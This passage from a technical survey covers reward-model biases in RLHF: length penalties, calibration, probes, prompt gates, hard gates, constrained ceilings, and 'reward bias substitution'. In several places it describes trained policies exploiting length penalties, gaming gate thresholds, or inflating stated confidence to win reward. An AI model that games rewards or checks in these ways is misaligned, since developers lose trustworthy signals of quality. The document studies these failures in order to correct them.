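| None | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| $\lambda=0.27$, from HelpSteer | 0 | −0.10 |
| $\lambda=0.10$, from HelpSteer2 | 0.16 | 0 |

The HelpSteer penalty turns HelpSteer2's slight preference for verbose responses into a larger preference for terse ones. A response with a verbosity score of 4 loses 1.08 points relative to one with a score of 0, but 0.40 points would have been enough to remove the correlation.

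ArmoRM's penalty carries the same risk, since the policy's responses may differ from those in UltraFeedback. A developer should estimate $\lambda$ on the current policy's responses, using the reward heads' predictions rather than the original labels, because the heads may depend on length more than the annotators did.

### Useful length and padding

Even a penalty estimated on the right responses can be too large, because zero correlation is often the wrong target. Suppose a reward equals true quality $q$ plus a bias of $b$ for each unit of length $L$, and true quality itself rises by $c$ per unit of length on average. The regression slope is then

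$$\lambda=b+c$$

and the corrected reward is

$$r'=q+bL-(b+c)L=q-cL$$

The correction removes the bias but also penalizes useful length. If $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.2 per hundred words, the original reward is too high by 0.1 for each hundred words, and the corrected reward is too low by 0.2. When $c$ is larger than $b$, forcing the correlation to zero does more harm than leaving the bias alone.

A correlation measures only the sum $b+c$. To estimate $b$ alone, a developer needs pairs of responses that differ only in padding. Such pairs are hard to produce, as the failed length edits described earlier showed.

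Quality can also rise with length for reasons unrelated to detail. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Disagreeing politely may take more words. A length penalty would then favour flattery in these cases.

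### Post-hoc calibration

Huang and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect a batch of responses with their rewards and lengths, then estimate the average reward at each length with a local regression. For a response of 1,000 characters, the regression gives most weight to responses of similar length and little to those with unusual rewards. Subtracting the estimate $\hat m$ gives the calibrated reward:

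$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat m(|y|)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters. The estimated relation can be a curve, so the method can handle a reward that rises steeply up to 500 characters and then levels off. A few hundred responses are enough, and 300,000 take about 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues openly state their central assumption that, for responses of any two lengths, the expected difference in true quality is zero. In the notation above, this means $c = 0$.

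On RewardBench, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character reduced it only to 0.21. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty overwhelms one model's reward and hardly affects another's. Applying the fixed penalty and then calibrating raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across the 33 models, and no model lost much more than one point.

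They also trained policies on preferences labelled with calibrated rewards and tested them on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. A regression predicts GPT-4's preference from the models, the instruction and the difference in length, and the length-controlled win rate is the one it predicts when that difference is zero. Compared with the original rewards, calibration raised this win rate by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for those based on Gemma-2-9B.

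These gains are large, but the measure, like the method, can remove credit for useful detail as well as for padding. Because it sets the length difference to zero, a policy that has become too terse may lose little of its score. The regression also requires knowing which model wrote each response, so it can't serve as a reward.

A more serious problem is that Huang and colleagues estimate the length effect across all prompts together. Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation grew slightly. The table gives averages over the five models, along with results for a second method, a linear probe:

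| | Uncorrected | Post-hoc calibration | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of chosen answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

For one small Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval went from +0.09 to −0.23. The correction appeared successful when measured by the pooled correlation, but shorter answers now tended to score higher than longer answers to the same prompt, and these comparisons decide which response wins.

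This is the difference between pooled and within-prompt covariance again, and the same remedy applies. A developer with several responses per prompt can subtract each prompt's average reward $\bar r_x$ and average length $\bar L_x$ first:

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_x)(L-\bar L_x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\bar L_x)^2\big]}$$

Centring doesn't separate padding from useful length, though. Within a prompt, the slope is still the sum of the two effects.

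### Removing a length direction from the reward model

The linear probe, from Fein and colleagues, comes closer to isolating padding. They run the reward model on concise and padded versions of correct answers and record its internal list of numbers for each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. For any new response with internal numbers $h$, they remove the component along that direction before the final layer calculates the reward:

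$$h' = h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Both versions of an answer are correct, so the direction should reflect padding more than content. The correction can either lower or raise the correlation between reward and length. With a probe built from mathematics answers, the correlation on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for the Skywork model that had penalised padding.

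The benefits for selection are modest. Nearly all the gain in GSM8K accuracy came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, the corrected choices had length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4% for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the fifth. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

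For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new probes instead of reusing those for mathematics. The new probes compare naturally long and short responses to the same prompt. These responses differ in content as well as padding, so the probes may also remove some useful information.

### Separating length during training

*ODIN* (2024) reduces the influence of length during reward model training. It trains two heads on the usual human preference data, one for quality and one for length. Extra loss terms push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

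Zhilin Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's verbosity ratings separately should be better able to distinguish verbosity from quality. Their goodness score leaves out the verbosity head, much as ODIN discards its length head. But the HelpSteer2 training loss doesn't stop the helpfulness head from using length as well, whereas ODIN's loss penalises this directly.

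However, ODIN's loss doesn't distinguish between the reasons people preferred the longer response. If they chose it because it included a step the shorter one lacked, some of the reward for that step may go to the length head, which ODIN discards.

Training methods of this kind don't always remove the correlation on new data either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and formatting of responses. The paper's own method had the lowest correlation between reward and length, but it was still 0.468.

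Counterfactual data give the reward model direct evidence about padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing preference pairs in which neither response was verbose, had GPT-4o pad the rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. They did the same for four other features, including jargon and vagueness, and added ordinary preference pairs to keep the training data realistic.

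Adding new examples to correct the reward models' preferences reduced their disagreement with the majority of three human judges by only 3.4 percentage points on length, compared with 22.8 on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement rose for two other features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had no excess preference for either feature before the correction, so the new examples pushed them too far.

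Because the padded response is marked as worse in every new example, a reward model could fit them all by learning that long responses are bad. Adding pairs in which the longer response is preferred because it contains something necessary would make that shortcut fail. A developer could create these pairs by deleting an essential step from a good response and marking the shortened version as worse.

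### Length terms in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The policy $\pi$ has an implicit reward, which compares its probability of writing a response with that of the model it started from, $\pi_0$:

$$\hat r=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Several variants add a correction for length. As Lamparth and colleagues show, the ideal solution of one of them, R-DPO, is the policy that DPO would reach if the implicit reward were $\hat r-\alpha|y|$. R-DPO is therefore a fixed length penalty in another form, and a value of $\alpha$ chosen on one dataset can overcorrect on the next, just as $\lambda$ can. SimPO instead divides the log-probability of a response by its length and doesn't use the starting model at all.

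A developer can also correct the pairs before training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to learn the curve relating length to reward, and uses the corrected reward to choose the better response in each pair. The chosen and rejected responses then differ less in length than under the other methods it tested. This limits what the policy can learn from length, but a pair in which the better response needs to be longer may be removed or have its chosen and rejected responses swapped.

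### Penalties that adapt to the prompt

The corrections so far apply one rule about length to every prompt. Several methods from 2026 set the penalty separately for each one.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* compares each response's length with that of a baseline response to the same prompt from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the ratio of the two lengths. Halving a reward of 4 lowers it to 2, but halving a reward of −4 raises it to −2, so a simple multiplier would reward the policy for making a bad response longer. The company's formula therefore reverses the effect for negative rewards. The policy exploited every simpler additive or milder multiplicative penalty that the company tried.

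*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025 for tasks with a checkable answer. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\bar L_x}{s_x}\right)$$

where $\bar L_x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\alpha=0.5$, a correct response of average length gets 0.75, one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.63, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.87. Hard problems, whose correct solutions are all long, don't incur a larger penalty than easy ones.

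The second method's average comes from the policy's own responses, so it falls as they get shorter, and the penalty keeps pushing towards even shorter ones. Checking the answer limits this, because a response too short to reach the right answer gets no reward, but open-ended requests have no such check. The first method is safer for these requests because its baseline stays fixed during training. However, if Qwen3-235B, which supplied the baseline, writes too much or too little for some kind of request, the policy will learn to do the same.

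Both methods assume that shorter is better, other things being equal. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) lets the direction vary. For each question $q$, it compares the accuracy of short and long reasoning, and sets $d(q)$ to −1 if short reasoning is more accurate, +1 if long reasoning is, and 0 if they tie. The reward is

$$r=y+d(q)\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. The length term never exceeds 1, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one to the same question, however long or short it is.

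This method comes closest to estimating $c$ for each prompt, but it depends on a program that can mark answers right or wrong. Open-ended requests would need human ratings instead. A developer could approximate the method by grouping prompts by task type and using ratings that people gave with length in mind to estimate whether longer responses to each type tend to be better.

### Choosing a correction

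The methods differ mainly in what they assume about length and in the data they need.

| Method | Assumption | Needs | Typical sign of overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's penalty | Any linear relation with verbosity is bias | A verbosity head and a reference dataset | Thorough answers lose points when the policy's responses differ from the reference data |
| Post-hoc calibration | Average quality is the same at every length | A few hundred scored responses | Shorter responses to the same prompt win although the pooled correlation is near zero |
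| ODIN | Quality shouldn't correlate with length in the preference data | Retraining | Necessary detail earns little reward |
| Linear probe | One internal direction captures the bias | Concise and padded versions of good answers | Accuracy falls on tasks unlike those used to build the probe |
| Counterfactual data | The added text is worthless | Rewritten responses and retraining | The shorter response wins even when it is incomplete |
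| Baseline length per prompt | The baseline length suits the prompt | One reference response per prompt | Answers are too short wherever the baseline is |

Overcorrection is easiest to see on tasks that need detail. A policy's instructions for moving a database to a new server might list the main steps but leave out the backup. A short question about a date would not reveal this fault, nor would an average over all prompts. Before training, a developer should collect pairs in which the longer response is better because of its content, and check that the corrected reward still scores it higher. A second set of pairs that differ only in padding shows whether the correction is large enough. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a test of the second kind, comparing the rewards for lengthened and shortened rewrites of the same response.

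If the reward model passes both tests without a correction, it doesn't need one. Otherwise, a penalty based on centred lengths and estimated on the policy's own responses is a reasonable first choice, because it takes little compute and is easy to reverse. Starting with a fraction of the estimated $\lambda$ reduces the risk of penalising useful length. Retraining with counterfactual pairs is a better option when no single penalty passes both tests.

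### Rated verbosity or a token count

Any length penalty also needs a measure of length. One advantage of rated verbosity is that it is relative to the prompt, whereas a raw count gives every extra word the same weight.

But the ratings are noisy. If a verbosity rating has reliability $R$, the estimated $\lambda$ is only $R$ times what it should be, and a share $1-R$ of the dependence on true verbosity remains. HelpSteer2 averages the ratings of three annotators, which gives a reliability of about 0.78, so 22% of the dependence remains. With a single annotator, about 45% would remain. The correlation with the verbosity ratings would be zero in both cases, so the developer wouldn't notice the remaining dependence. A verbosity head averages out much of this noise, but subtracting its prediction rewards the policy for any text that the head wrongly scores as concise.

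A token count has neither problem. A character count works too, and it doesn't depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Neither count captures formatting, which often changes along with length. For this reason, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text separately.

A token count relative to a baseline for the prompt is probably the better control for training, since it keeps most of the advantage of rated verbosity and the policy can't distort it. The ratings are still useful for checking the baseline. If annotators find responses of the baseline length too terse for a type of task, the developer should raise the baseline for that type.

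## Gating attributes by prompt or by condition

Most of the corrections so far set an attribute's weight in advance, whereas gating lets the weight depend on the case. With a soft gate, the weights depend on the prompt, so safety can count heavily in a question about medication and hardly at all in an algebra problem. With a hard gate, one attribute counts only if another passes a test. For example, a reward might give credit for brevity only if the answer is correct.

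### ArmoRM's prompt gate

ArmoRM, the 2024 reward model with 19 heads, has a soft gate. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues started from a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B, kept its internal layers fixed, and fitted the heads by linear regression. Five heads predict HelpSteer's ratings, five predict UltraFeedback's, and five predict ratings of code. One predicts whether a response is safe, and the other three predict overall quality scores from different datasets.

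The gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers. Its input is the list of numbers that the language model produces at the end of the prompt, before the response begins. From this it calculates a value $z_i$ for each head, and a softmax function turns these values into weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},\qquad R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y)$$

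$r_i'$ is the score from head $i$ after the verbosity penalty. Wang and colleagues trained the gate by freezing everything else and fitting $R$ to pairs of responses from ten preference datasets, as for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

These were the results on RewardBench, in percent:

| Category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat-Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
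| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

In 2024 this put a model with 8 billion parameters almost level with NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model, at 89.3. Later models have passed both. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, reused the gate with heads that predict a range of possible ratings, and scored 91.2 against 90.8 for ArmoRM. (Those two averages leave out the older test sets, which is why ArmoRM's score appears as both 89.0 and 90.8.)

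The gate's contribution is unknown. ArmoRM differs from the Bradley-Terry model in its rating data, 19 heads and verbosity penalty as well as its gate, and the paper doesn't test the gate and the penalty separately. It also doesn't compare the gate with a single fixed set of 19 weights trained on the same pairs with the same penalty. That comparison is worth running when building a gate, because fitting 19 weights takes almost no compute.

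Adaptive weights don't always help. *SMOPD* (2026) merges several teacher models, trained with different priorities among the rewards, into one student. Giving a teacher more weight where the student was failing that teacher's reward did not consistently work better than equal weights.

### Why the weights are not reasons

Wang and colleagues wanted people to be able to see why a reward model prefers a response. Their example is a score that is due 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. Gate weights can't provide that kind of explanation when two heads are nearly identical.

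Suppose one head predicts correctness and another predicts truthfulness, and both overrate confident responses. Response A is plainly worded, while Response B is slightly worse but sounds more confident.

| Response | True quality | Correctness head | Truthfulness head | Reward, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Weights 3 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
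| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

B wins whether the gate puts 90% of the weight on correctness or 90% on truthfulness. If the two heads were identical, the reward would also be the same, since moving weight $\delta$ from one to the other changes it by $\delta(r_2-r_1)=0$. Training on comparisons then can't determine the split. Someone reading the weights might conclude that truthfulness hardly mattered for this prompt, or that it mattered more than anything else, depending on where training stopped.

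Near-duplicate attributes in real data cause almost as much trouble. In HelpSteer2, the difference between the helpfulness and correctness scores has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. If a gate splits all its weight between these two attributes, shifting 0.2 of that weight from one to the other typically changes the reward by only 0.09 points, while the rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.25.

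ArmoRM probably has several pairs of overlapping attributes. Wang and colleagues noticed that HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness are very similar, but kept them separate because different raters had scored them under different guidelines. Keeping them separate is sensible for predicting ratings, but it makes the gating weights harder to interpret.

The weights a gate gives to redundant inputs can be arbitrary. In *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling*, Nabian and Choudhry (2025) trained a softmax gate to combine three models' predictions of the air pressure on a car's surface. When they replaced one model's predictions with a copy of another's, the gate gave the two identical inputs very different weights. To fix this, they added a term to the training loss that favours evenly spread weights. In theory, this gives exact copies equal weights,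 but the equal split is only a convention. In a reward model, the same term would also favour whichever quality has the most heads. Only one of ArmoRM's 19 heads predicts safety, so an even gate would give safety about 5% of the weight.

The data determine the combined weight of a group of near-duplicate attributes much better than how that weight is split among them. A developer can report the combined weight, or average the duplicates into one head before training the gate. Training the gate several times from different starting points will also show which weights are stable.

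Even a stable weight doesn't prove that an attribute caused a preference. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) divided ArmoRM's reward into the contributions of its 64 internal components, then replaced each component's output and measured how far the reward moved. Across three pairs of responses, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.03. The sample is very small and the test covered internal components rather than attribute heads, but the same caution applies to gate weights. A developer can test whether a head matters by removing it, rescaling the other weights and counting how many preferences change.

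### Biases that all the heads share

The table also shows why a softmax gate can't remove a shared bias. Confidence adds 0.2 to B's score on one head and 0.3 on the other, so any non-negative weights that add to 1 leave a bias between 0.2 and 0.3. Weights of 3 and −2 would cancel it, but a softmax can't produce a negative weight. Weights that large would also amplify the heads' errors, as whitening does.

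Subtracting verbosity before gating addresses length bias, but other shared biases remain. In Nadaf's test of just two response pairs, ArmoRM gave higher rewards to more confident wording. The internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity also pointed broadly the same way, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.95 (1 would mean identical directions). A bias along their shared component will affect all four.

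### When weights should depend on the prompt

Suppose a developer compares two responses to an algebra question. One scores 4 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and the other scores 3 and 4. Two responses to a question about mixing cleaning products get the same pairs of scores. The developer wants the more helpful response to the algebra question and the safer response to the cleaning question. Fixed weights can't rank both preferred responses first, because they rank identical scores identically. A soft gate can, because it changes the weights with the prompt. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proves a similar result for merging specialised models. If the best mixture varies with the prompt, weights that depend on the prompt reach combinations of rewards that no fixed mixture can.

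A softmax gate can't reverse an attribute's direction. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a yes-or-no question about a song, for which the shorter response was better. A gate could reduce the weight on verbosity almost to zero for that question, but it couldn't penalize verbosity.

ArmoRM's gate also computes the weights from the prompt alone, without using the response. If someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, the prompt looks harmless, and the gate might give safety 3% of the weight and helpfulness 97%. A response that recommends mixing bleach with acid might score 0 for safety instead of 1, but it would lose only 0.03 points. Scoring 0.04 higher on helpfulness would more than offset this. Letting the gate take the response as input might help, but then a policy could learn to write responses that shift weight towards the attributes on which they score well. Requiring a minimum safety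 score is a more direct solution.

### Rewards with conditions

A hard gate can represent preferences that a weighted sum can't. The two policies described earlier had the same average total for usefulness and safety, but only the first wrote responses that were both useful and safe. If usefulness counts only when safety is at least 3, the first policy averages 2 points for usefulness and the second averages 0.

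Meituan used several hard gates to train LongCat-Flash. As Bai and colleagues describe them, a response that fails any essential criterion in its rubric gets a rubric reward of 0. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted share of criteria it satisfies. A second gate limits the score from a general preference model when the rubric reward is below 0.5:

$$r_{\text{pref}}'=\min(r_{\text{rubric}},\,r_{\text{pref}})\quad\text{if } r_{\text{rubric}}<0.5$$

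The length reward has a similar limit. A writing response that fails one essential criterion therefore loses all three of its rewards. Bai and colleagues wanted to stop responses from making up for missing requirements by being fluent or concise. Their experiments test the normalisation and whitening in RDPO but not the gates, so they don't show whether the gates helped.

*GDPO* does test a gate, in its mathematics experiment with separate rewards for correctness and length. With equal weights, a short wrong answer was worth as much as a long correct one, and the policy could earn points for brevity on problems it couldn't yet solve. The conditioned version paid the length reward only for correct answers:

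| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | Plain length reward | Conditioned | Over the limit before training | Plain length reward | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% | 53.1% | 57.7% | 85.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% | 57.2% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 59.7% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| MATH | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 26.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
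| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Conditioning raised accuracy on three of the five benchmarks but also produced more overlong answers. The 4.6-point gain on AIME amounts to only one or two problems, since the test has 30. Changing the reward weights also had a more predictable effect. Lowering the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, unlike with the plain reward.

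The gate worked less well without GDPO's separate normalisation of each reward. Under ordinary GRPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% but lowered accuracy on MATH, AMC and Olympiad, and 29.2% of AIME answers went over the limit.

### Ceilings for correlated rewards

An attribute may also need an upper limit, because a reward can stop tracking quality once training has pushed it far enough. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this with two correlated rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of six other text measures as a proxy for true quality.

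When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. Correlation between the rewards makes the peak in each run an unreliable limit for that reward, because training on one reward also changes the other, and training on both can lead to combinations that neither separate run reached. The researchers therefore fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards and used its highest point, which differed from the separate peaks.

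Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each average reward at its target:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]=\theta_i$$

KL measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_0$, and $\theta_i$ is the target for reward $i$, here 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent. During training, the weight on each reward rises while the average reward is below its target and falls once the average is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down.

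Constraining the rewards to these targets gave better quality than a weighted sum tuned with the same number of runs, and quality stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets taken from the separate runs. Maximising the weighted sum while forbidding either reward from exceeding its limit did less well than the other constrained methods, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

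The experiment supports setting limits jointly when rewards correlate, but it is weak evidence of how much ceilings would help a modern model. Moskovitz and colleagues tested only two rewards and deliberately chose quality measures that would fall if either rose too far. The method also needs some access to true quality during training, which usually means paying for human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with a single learned reward, taking the most conservative of several estimated ceilings.

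Minimum levels can work in a similar way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training that maximises one main objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. These thresholds apply to averages, so a policy can meet a minimum average safety of 3 with half its responses at 4 and half at 2. A developer who needs every response to score at least 3 must gate each response individually.

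### How gates can hide redundancy

A hard gate can fix a rare conflict between near-duplicate attributes. For example, a mostly wrong response beat a mostly accurate one by 5.20 to 5.05 under NVIDIA's goodness score. If helpfulness and coherence counted only when correctness was at least 2, the mostly wrong response would score 0.80 and the mostly accurate one would still score 5.05.

But the gate doesn't change how the responses that pass are scored, so helpfulness and correctness are still double counted. A developer who noticed this only because a few bad responses scored highest might now think the problem was solved. Soft gates can also hide the double counting, because weights spread evenly over the heads look balanced even when most of the heads measure the same quality.

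Hard gates also create correlation of their own. Suppose a share $p$ of answers are correct and a share $q$ are short, independently of each other. If brevity counts only for correct answers, the correlation between the two rewards rises from 0 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}}$$

which is 0.90 when half the answers are correct and 90% are short. The gate also changes the balance between the rewards. With equal written weights, getting an answer right is now worth 1.9 points on average instead of 1, while keeping it short is worth 0.5 instead of 1. Some of the benefit of a gate may come simply from this shift in weight.

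The developer intends this correlation, so removing it by whitening would work against the gate. The format reward whose weight turned negative in the mathematics experiment by Olaleye and colleagues was gated in this way. It is better to measure overlap and merge duplicates before applying any gates.

Duplicate essential criteria do a different kind of damage, because each one can reject a response on its own. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses on each essential criterion, four copies of the same criterion reject 19% of good responses, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

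### Sparse signals and threshold gaming

Even when essential criteria are distinct, requiring a response to pass all of them can leave too little to learn from. If responses pass each of five criteria 70% of the time, independently, only 17% pass all five and receive any reward. A group in which every response gets the same reward provides no learning signal for GRPO. With groups of eight, no response receives a reward in 23% of groups, and this rises to 80% with ten criteria.

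Partial credit reduces the problem. In its coding experiments, *GDPO* rewards the share of tests that a program passes and gives the length reward only if the program passes all of them. A program that fails some tests can still get a higher reward by passing one more. Developers should also keep the list of essential criteria short and check how often the untrained policy meets all of them.

The opposite risk is that the policy learns only to clear the threshold. Under Meituan's rule, a response with a preference score of 0.9 gains 0.41 points from that score alone when its rubric reward rises from 0.49 to 0.50. That encourages the policy to satisfy whichever criterion is easiest. Score errors also matter most near the threshold. If a head's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a response that deserves 2.8 will pass a threshold of 3 about 31% of the time, and training reinforces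 the responses that pass.

A gradual gate spreads the gain over a range of scores:

$$r_{\text{gated}}=r\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{c-t}{s}\right)$$

where $c$ is the score that the gate depends on, $t$ is the threshold and $s$ sets how gradual the change is. It makes gaming less profitable but lets a response that narrowly fails keep some of its reward, so it suits brevity better than safety. In either case, $c$ should keep its own term in the reward, so that improving beyond the threshold still pays.

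Both kinds of gate rely on $r$ never being negative. If $r$ is negative, setting it to zero raises the score of a response that failed the test. Meituan avoids this by rescaling the preference model's scores to between 0 and 1. The scores from ArmoRM's heads can be negative after the verbosity penalty, so a developer who gates them should give failed responses the lowest possible score instead of zero.

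## Checking a correction after training

Most of the corrections described so far rely on numbers estimated from a fixed set of responses, called audit data. Developers usually test a correction on audit data too, for example by checking that length no longer correlates with the reward, or that the reward model still picks the better response in each RewardBench pair. But a policy trained on the corrected reward writes different responses, and the correction may fail on those. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure "reward bias substitution", in which removing one bias from a reward leads the policy to exploit another.

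### Why a clean result on audit data can mislead

If a developer estimates a length penalty by regression on the audit data, the corrected reward is uncorrelated with length on that data by construction, so checking the correlation there only confirms that the arithmetic was done correctly.

Training then changes which responses matter. Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy under that objective is

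$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training makes high-reward responses more likely by multiplying the probabilities the starting model gave them. Changes in length, confidence and accuracy therefore depend on how these attributes are correlated in the starting model's responses. The correlations may be quite different in audit data from other models.

Removing one feature from a reward can also increase the influence of the rest. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, stated confidence and accuracy, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, and falls to 1.41 when length is removed. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a response that is one standard deviation more confident than the others now gains 0.71 instead of 0.58. The gain from accuracy grows by the same factor, but confidence may be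 much easier to increase.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on how true quality differs between the two policies and on whether the correction changed the average of any irrelevant feature other than its target. A feature is irrelevant if it adds nothing to true quality once the other features are known.

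| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changed | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

These definitions count a change in either direction, so a length correction that also makes a policy less overconfident has a side effect, even though most developers would welcome it. Recording whether each feature increased or decreased is therefore useful.

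The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to estimate the correction. A penalty fitted to language-model judges' preferences may differ from one fitted to human preferences, and one may work while the other overcorrects.

### Two theorems about what a check can show

The first theorem is that success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical audit data. The proof is an example, given here with slightly different numbers. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, while true quality is accuracy alone. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so the correction removes only length.

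If the features of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, training on a reward with coefficients $c$ moves their averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of every other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, four starting models give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
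|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same in all four rows, so any score calculated from them must be the same, even if it also uses the true quality of every audit response. Adding audit responses or features to the benchmark doesn't help, because the rows differ in their starting models.

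This proves that such cases exist, but audit scores still have some use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others with ten reward models of varying accuracy. The models' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the results of optimising for their reward. The rank correlation was 0.75 with best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning.

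The proof also requires audit data that differ from the starting model's responses. If a developer samples the audit responses from the starting model and knows $\beta$, they can estimate the averages that training would produce by weighting each response by $e^{R/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

Halving a reward has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$, but it doesn't change any rankings, so RewardBench accuracy stays the same. Corrections usually change the spread of the reward, which a benchmark based only on rankings can't measure.

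According to the second theorem, a developer can tell the outcomes apart using responses from both trained policies, provided the developer also measures true quality and every irrelevant feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by the averages of those quantities. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure.

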